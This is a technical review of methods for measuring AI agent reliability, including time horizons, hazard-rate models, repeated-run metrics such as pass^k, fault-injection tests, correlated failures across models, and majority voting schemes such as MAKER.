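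The trend in time horizons is much more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If everyone METR timed were twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

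In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, they fitted a relationship that did not have to be a straight line. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly as METR assumes elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two jumps look equal on METR's chart.

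Time horizons also differ by field. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen than for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is similar for real research work. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and estimated that METR-style 80% horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times too long. This implies horizons on internal work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

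Naam inferred the METR-style figures from another index of model ability, so the ratios are uncertain. Part of the gap may also arise because METR times professionals who are new to each project. An insider would finish the same job sooner, so the job counts as a longer task on METR's scale than on a company's. But a factor of 33 is too large for this to explain all of it, and METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

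### Success rates with a half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simpler curve than METR's. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, its success rate is again p^n, with n counting those minutes instead of steps. Success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

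Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

A constant hazard fixes the ratio between any two horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 |
| 90% | about 1/7 |
| 99% | about 1/70 |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 |

METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio of one third, given the noise. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about two more years.

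Ord compared the curves by eye and found that the exponential fit METR's first data about as well as the logistic, with one parameter fewer. It fit the human results less well. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would put their success rate at 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another possibility was that the data mixed people of different abilities.

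### Evidence for a falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls. Zhao reports that Hamilton estimated this parameter at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard at every task length, but their shape parameter had hardly changed.

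In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because every model's shape parameter was below 1. On this new view, the half-life model underestimates success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimates it on shorter ones. The overestimate matters more to anyone who needs a reliable agent, because agents reach high success rates only on short tasks.

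In Hamilton's comparison, METR's logistic curve fit slightly better than the Weibull. Ord still leans towards the Weibull as more plausible a priori, but accepts that the data aren't enough to decide between the two.

METR's March note compared the logistic with eleven alternatives, including the Weibull. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the left-out results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted them best. The Weibull and most other versions of the logistic did almost as well.

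The note also showed a weakness in METR's standard logistic curve, which can give a model a lower 50% horizon for better results. The curve makes failure on very short tasks extremely unlikely, so when a strong model fails a few, the whole curve has to flatten to fit them. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

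One alternative avoids the problem by capping success at 99.5% even for the shortest tasks, on the assumption that agents, like people, sometimes fail at trivial things. With that cap, there is no 99.9% horizon.

### One 12-hour horizon, several answers at 99%

An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon shows how much depends on the choice of curve. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is

12 hours × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 10.4 minutes

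A Weibull curve raises that ratio of logarithms to the power 1/shape. With a shape of 0.7, the 99% horizon falls to 1.7 minutes.

The logistic calculation requires a slope. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives a slope of about 0.6. METR's Weibull fit for the same model implies a shape parameter of about 0.5, below Hamilton's range.

| Curve with a 12-hour 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
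|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 2 hours 23 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 16% |
| Weibull, shape 0.5 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 9 seconds | 25% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 1 hour 11 minutes | 20 seconds | 30% |

The last two curves give nearly the same horizon at 80% success but differ by a factor of two at 99%. The gap can be much larger; Ord reports that in Hamilton's analysis the Weibull 99% horizon was one-twentieth of the logistic one.

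Even two versions of the logistic curve, fitted to the same test results, give very different horizons. With the shared slope that predicted best in METR's comparison, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to about 8 hours 20 minutes, but its 99% horizon rises from about 20 seconds to about 2 minutes.

### Different tasks or different moments

A more basic problem with all these fits is that METR's data record only whether an agent completed each task, not when it failed. Each task has a single length, so the apparent hazard in the sixth hour comes from comparing success on five-hour tasks with success on a different set of six-hour tasks. The data therefore don't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

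A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even if no agent ever becomes safer, just as a mix of sturdy and fragile machines can. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, and that at every task length half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent's half-life is 16 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones.

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard per hour |
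|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 0.18 |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 0.09 |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 0.05 |
| 16 hours | 50% | about 0% | 25% | 0.04 |

The apparent hazard falls to about a sixth of its one-hour value because hard tasks make up less of the successes as tasks get longer. At 16 hours, nearly every success is on an easy task. An analyst who saw only the column for all tasks would find a 50% horizon of about 3 hours and, assuming a constant hazard, predict a 2.5% success rate at 16 hours. The observed rate is 25%, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the hazard declines as the agent works.

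METR's results for GPT-5 show that real tasks differ in difficulty at least this much. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the model's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome was therefore the same on every run for about two-thirds of the tasks. If each task had a 50% chance of success, six independent runs would all have the same outcome on only 3% of them. With the example's mix of easy and hard tasks, that figure would still be only about 45% at the 3-hour mark.

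Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models and tasks. A standard fit that assumes the runs are independent predicts that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should be unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks an agent can do more than how often it fails at a task it can usually do.

Ord had anticipated the objection in a 2025 footnote, pointing out that averaging over tasks with different constant hazards would make the overall hazard seem to decline. Zhao turned this point into a proof that a suitable mixture of constant hazards can exactly produce any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 1 or less. A logistic curve meets this condition if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 meets it, with a ratio of about a tenth.

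Zhao also shows that the fitted Weibull shape is only a lower limit on the shape within a task, if tasks differ only in how fast the hazard builds up and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Under these conditions, Hamilton's 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during a run. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied the difficulty, and the fitted shape was 0.53.

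The human shape parameter of 0.37 is even harder to interpret, because the data combine different people as well as different tasks. It may reflect better recovery from mistakes, as Ord first suggested, but a wide range of ability among those people would have the same effect.

### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task helps to separate the explanations, since both runs face the same difficulty. If the hazard is constant, two 4-hour runs carry the same total hazard as one 8-hour run, so the chance that both 4-hour runs succeed equals the chance that the 8-hour run does. In the example, both chances are 36%, and the analyst doesn't need to know which tasks are easy. If the hazard rises during a task, a single run has the same chance of success as the two 4-hour runs at some length below 8 hours. If the hazard falls, the matching length is above 8 hours.

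Zhao applies this reasoning to Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which compared the 50% horizon for a single run with the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time. The four-run horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, whereas a constant hazard predicts 4 times shorter. The measured ratio corresponds to a Weibull shape of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises over time, the opposite of what the original fit suggested. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses also finds shapes above 1 after allowing for differences between tasks.

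That still doesn't prove that agents become more error-prone as they work. It would if the first hour of an eight-hour task were as hard as a one-hour task. But in Zhao's experiments, lengthening a task could make its early steps harder, and METR's records of final outcomes can't rule out the same effect in its tasks.

Whether the hazard rises or falls during a run affects how an operator should manage an agent. If it really rises, restarting the agent with a clean context halfway through might help. If it falls, a restart would lose the benefit of having survived so far. With a mixture of constant hazards, a restart would make no difference.

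### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR reports time horizons only at 50% and 80% success. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, because a smaller or more uniform set could easily miss the kinds of task an agent fails. In early 2026 the whole suite had only 228 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours long.

The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and makes human completion times hard to measure. And nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks had a broken scoring program or an impossible instruction, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The January version of the suite had 66 very short tasks, so a single faulty one would lower an agent's score on that set by 1.5 percentage points.

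A few flawed benchmark tasks hardly affect the 50% time horizon, which is a good reason for METR to use it as the headline figure. But METR also acknowledges that some work, where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. For such work, a 12-hour horizon at 50% success does not mean that an operator can hand over every task shorter than 12 hours.

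METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have had very similar trends. This would happen if the curve of success against task length kept its shape as models improved, because every horizon would then be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. That fraction would still be unknown. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is 10 minutes on the most favourable curve in the comparison and 9 seconds on the least favourable. If horizons double every 3.6 months, growing from 9 seconds to 10 minutes would take almost two years.

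## Repeated-run and fault-injection tests of AI agents

A time horizon averages over many tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent that completes a task today would complete it again tomorrow. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and never the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task.

Researchers can tell the two apart by running each task several times. pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, while the similarly named pass@k is the probability that it succeeds at least once in those k attempts.

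| Agent | One attempt | At least one of 8 (pass@8) | All 8 (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | almost 100% | 17% |

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers' requests, such as refunds and flight changes. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate

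pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. If an agent solves a task in 4 of 5 runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so its pass^2 on that task is 60%.

Squaring the observed success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates on average. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, squaring the rate observed over five runs gives 30% on average instead of 25%. The order of the steps also matters. Averaging over the tasks before taking the eighth power gives 17% for both agents in the table.

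### Twenty attempts at each task

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had agents attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. The tasks come from retail, travel, car insurance, and the support desks of a bank and a consultancy. The agent talks to a simulated user and looks up and changes records. Programs then check the database, so an attempt fails if the agent announces a refund it never made, or makes the correct refund but also changes another customer's order.

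| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5's average success rate was only 9 percentage points higher than Kimi-K3's, but the number of tasks it solved in every run was nearly three times as high. Even Kimi-K3's chance of success varied widely between tasks. An agent with a 57.4% chance of success on every attempt at every task would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 67,000.

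Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. That figure is useful to someone who can easily check each result and start again from a clean copy of the database. An operator who lets the model change real records gets only one attempt, which fails about half the time.

In about 80% of the failures, averaged over the models, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet precondition. The share was 97% for GPT-6 Astra. A rule-based classifier put each failed run in a single category, so these figures describe the visible problem and not necessarily its cause.

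An agent can be consistent because it always fails, so consistency alone is no reason to trust it. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at every task in a group of 18. In another group of 48 tasks, Sonnet 5 solved 48% of the tasks at least once but only 29% every time.

Repeated runs can also show whether a change to an agent helps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved only if every run succeeds, then compares two versions of an agent with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status differs between them. Suppose a new prompt makes 12 tasks consistently solved, but 3 others stop being consistently solved. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen 3.5% of the time. If it instead gained 30 tasks and lost 21, the net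 gain would still be nine, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 26% of the time.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In the broadest of these studies, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. The other was τ-bench, from which they used 26 airline tasks after dropping 24 with known errors. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, tool faults and altered data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

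| Dimension | Main formula | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | average of (2p − 1)² | p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | A′/A, up to a maximum of 1 | A is normal accuracy and A′ is accuracy under changed conditions |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (c − y)² | c is stated confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | 1 − v × s | v is the share of tasks with a violation and s is their average severity |

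The consistency formula in the table covers outcomes. Two other measures, with equal weight, cover how similar the agent's actions are from run to run and how much its use of time and money varies. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

A task that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1 for outcome consistency. A task that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. With so few runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score zero, but would average 0.2 because five attempts often split unevenly by luck. The agent with an 80% chance on every task would average 0.49 instead of 0.36.

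A measure of reliability should include predictability because an operator can send doubtful cases to a person if the agent's confidence helps identify them. Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so an agent should succeed on 90% of the tasks for which it states 90% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the operator find the 30% it failed.

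### Results by dimension

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live dashboard, gives these averages over the two benchmarks:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Range over 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.76–0.96 |
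| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69–0.87 |

Claude 3 Haiku is more consistent than GPT-5.5 mainly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Most of the agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. The variation persisted even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Small rounding differences, which depend on what else a server is processing, can change a model's answer. The researchers warn that agents may be even less consistent in ordinary use, where some random sampling can improve accuracy.

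Calibration improved most. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures; only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. With most of these models, an operator would therefore gain little by sending the least confident fifth of cases to a person.

Violations became much rarer. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline tasks, according to Princeton's page on the model. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these figures include its mistakes.

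### Rewording and tool faults

Rabanser and colleagues found that technical faults reduced agents' accuracy less than rephrased requests did, a result they call counterintuitive. Across the 15 models, agents kept an average of 97% of their accuracy when tools failed and 86% when instructions were reworded. On the airline tasks, most recent models lost little accuracy from rewording, perhaps because the available tools leave few ways to misread a request. GAIA tasks are more open-ended, so a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search.

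GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction, adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those in real messages. The new versions were meant to keep the original meaning, but some didn't. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which answers part of the question. Other versions may have lost a detail the agent needed, so the 86% figure could be too high or too low.

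The tool faults were also milder than they sound. Researchers use fault injection, the deliberate creation of faults, because many real ones are too rare or unsafe to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. Here the injector interrupted 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode shows that it then retried each call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The share of calls on which the agent ever saw a fault was

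0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

An agent that made ten calls had a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault. Nine in ten faults were explicit errors, such as timeouts and lost connections, so the agent could see that something had gone wrong. The comparison is therefore between a new wording in every run and an occasional, usually explicit error.

Agents do much worse when a fault looks like a normal result than when a tool visibly fails. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve types of fault, with ten trials of each. On average, agents passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten trials when the tool visibly failed to run, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) used faults modelled on incidents in 1,774 repositories of software that connects agents to tools. These faults cut the task completion score from 8.08 to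 3.23, a 60% drop.

A fault-injection trial tests how an agent handles a fault only if the agent encounters it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) attached two kinds of fault to tools that each task was supposed to require, but the faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of the trials. Counting the other trials as successful recoveries would exaggerate the agents' robustness.

### How an agent's design changes the effect of a fault

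Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, which intercepts the language model's replies before they reach the rest of the agent system. It can block a reply, empty it, garble it or cut it off at 30% of its length. They tried 65 fault settings on five agent systems with four models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of problems solved fell by this many percentage points, averaged over the fault settings:

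| Agent system | GPT-5.2 | Seed-1.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (fixed sequence of stages) | 49.3 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 46.5 |
| MAD (agents debate) | 18.3 | 19.1 | 24.2 | 17.7 |
| AutoGen (agents converse) | 21.4 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| EvoMAC (agents revise repeatedly) | 23.5 | 20.6 | 18.5 | 19.9 |

According to the project page, the ranking is identical for all four models, but the table shows only that MapCoder always has the largest loss. The order of the other three systems varies by model. Replacing the model changed MapCoder's loss by less than 3 points, while replacing MapCoder with any of the other systems cut the loss by at least half. In a fixed sequence, each stage builds on the previous one's output, so there are few chances to correct a damaged reply.

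Blocked replies did less harm than shortened or empty ones because the systems detected the block and tried again. Shortened replies caused the largest losses, and their cause could be identified from the agents' output only 4.3% of the time. Models also diagnosed faults poorly in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which tested them on records of agent runs containing ten types of fault. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right type 24.8% of the time.

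Fault injection estimates an agent's coverage for a fault, which is how often the agent recovers once the fault has occurred. To predict a failure rate, an operator also needs to know how often the fault occurs in service, which fault injection doesn't measure. The coverage estimate has to come from the agent system the operator plans to use. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent setup per benchmark, so their near-perfect scores for tool faults may not apply to other designs.

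### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, but the lag is much smaller when progress is measured by the distance from a perfect score. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 54 percentage points and overall reliability by 15. Haiku already scored 0.69 out of 1 for reliability because it failed consistently and was highly robust, so the most that later models could gain was 31 points. Unreliability therefore fell by about half, while the error rate fell by about two-thirds.

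The choice of weights matters at least as much. Both models have an overall consistency of 0.72, but robustness rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and predictability from 0.43 to 0.82. Nearly all of the gain came from predictability, and a score based on consistency alone would show no progress. GPT-5.5 is not representative of the most accurate models, though. Its outcome consistency is 0.71, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for the four most accurate.

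*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the problem of weights by keeping the measures separate and calling for minimum results to be set before testing. This makes more sense when deciding whether to use an agent, because good calibration can't compensate for approving a loan on one run and refusing it on the next.

Rabanser and colleagues' measures still partly depend on accuracy, though they were designed to be independent of it. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so a rise in accuracy can raise predictability even if the agent gets no better at predicting its own mistakes. Across the 15 models, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, and the six most accurate models are also the six most reliable. On average, reliability is 2.6 points higher for every 10 additional points of accuracy.

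The lag is clearest on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's page on GPT-5.5 lists its reliability as 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on the airline tasks. The airline results are less certain because there are only 26 tasks. With so few, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and a rewording that reverses the result of one task changes accuracy by 4 points.

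The team has corrected the study once. The original formula for outcome consistency scored a task as zero unless all its runs had the same outcome. Agents could also find some GAIA answers in an input file or on public websites, and the final version blocks both. The general pattern held after these corrections, but the early consistency scores of 30% to 75% are out of date.

### Whether better agents will make reliability tests unnecessary

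Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. For example, Princeton's dashboard lists two models with accuracy of about 50%, one with an outcome consistency of 0.55 and the other with 0.67. One objection is that developers need only keep improving accuracy, since a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only close to perfection, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

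In the essay *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering. They doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the one from 90% to 99%, so they reject a linear extrapolation of the current trend, which would bring perfect reliability within three years.

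Even if each additional nine of reliability is equally hard to gain, progress need not be slow. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, each nine takes a fixed time, about a year if time horizons double every 3.6 months. A task that agents complete 90% of the time today would then reach 99.9% in about two years. This is far from certain, because agents may keep failing occasionally at easy tasks even as their horizons grow. Still, the possibility makes the pessimistic forecast look less secure than the measurements behind it.

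METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates is compatible with the claim that reliability lags, because an 80% horizon reflects average success across different tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks would have the same 80% horizon as one that solves every task 80% of the time. An agent's 50% and 80% horizons could both double while it remained just as erratic on the tasks it only sometimes solves.

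The other reason is that people give better agents longer tasks. If an agent has a constant hazard rate and completes 50% of one-hour tasks, it will complete 80% of 19-minute tasks. If the task length it can handle at each success rate doubles, it will complete 89% of 19-minute tasks. But if its owner then assigns it 39-minute tasks, one in five will still fail.

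## Tests of redundancy, checking and restarting

When an agent fails too often, its operator can have several copies do the same work and vote on the result, or check the work as it proceeds and redo any part that is wrong. Engineers have long used both methods on hardware. How well they work for learned systems depends on how often the copies make the same mistakes and how many mistakes the checks miss.

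### Voting

Suppose three agents answer the same question, each is wrong once in 1,000, and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or 3 in a million, a 333-fold improvement on one agent. The true figure is lower still if a question has many possible wrong answers, because two wrong agents outvote a correct one only when they agree with each other.

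If a tenth of each agent's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as an ambiguous instruction, all three agents are wrong together once in 10,000. This is a common-cause failure, like the shared credential in the database example. The independent errors add only about 2 in a million, so voting makes the system ten times as reliable instead of 333 times. Extra voters hardly help, since nine agents would still be wrong together once in 10,000. Even if the agents share only 1% of their errors, a wrong majority is four times as likely as it would be if all errors were independent, at 13 in a million.

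### Programs written by different people

In the 1980s some engineers relied on separately written programs to fail independently. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 entry tests, all 27 ran on the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared their results with those of a trusted program.

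Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs if failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Others handled only one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so they were not due to classmates thinking alike. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded only that voting might help less than it would if programs failed independently.

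Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Across five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, the agents wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures had been independent.

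The most common fault was again a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each.

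The remaining failures are almost exactly what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three programs would then fail on all 419 whenever it included at least two of those 18, as 31% of groups do. Using different programming languages did not eliminate shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and each had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

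### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

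Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models in general, even after the researchers allowed for such links. This makes voting less useful, because operators would choose accurate models. Part of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, though. If a key is wrong, the best models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

The 60% figure also can't be used directly in the voting calculation, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured joint failures directly in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. In each of 18,000 short missions, one agent passed its work to a second, and a program scored whether each agent had broken any fixed rules.

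| Pair of agents | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Different models, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Models from different companies | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When the two agents used the same model, both failed 90% of the missions that at least one of them failed. Using different models weakened the link between their failures, but most of it remained. Choosing those models from different companies rather than the same one made no consistent difference.

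A bad handoff from the first agent may have made the second fail, but copies of a model also failed together when they worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. In that setup, two copies both failed on 83–85% of the missions that at least one of them failed. These were mostly small models with high failure rates, so many of the joint failures may come from missions that were too hard for any of them. Stronger models would fail fewer missions, but the results give little reason to assume that their remaining failures would be independent.

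Linked failures help when a job needs every agent to succeed, just as linked errors help within a single task. The two agents running the same model both succeeded on 60% of missions, compared with the 38% expected if their failures were independent. But when one agent is a backup for the other, multiplying their failure rates greatly overstates how much the backup helps.

### A million steps without an error

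*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest positive result for voting. The system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that does not reason at length before answering.

Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but nothing else from the history. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It keeps querying the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next call.

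Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The winning answer is then right with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and the chance of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. Small increases in k have a huge effect:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of no mistakes, 1 error in 1,000 replies | Chance of no mistakes, 1 error in 100 replies |
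|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | 35% | about 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The model was nearly always right, so most moves needed only three valid replies, and the whole puzzle needed a little over 3 million.

The cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps, n, in proportion to n × ln(n). With one error in 1,000 replies, a 99.9% chance of success requires a lead of two votes for 1,000 moves, three for a million and four for a billion. This works only if votes are frequent. If each reply contained 100 moves and the model got each move right 99% of the time, only 37% of replies would be entirely correct, and the cost would rise exponentially as replies got longer.

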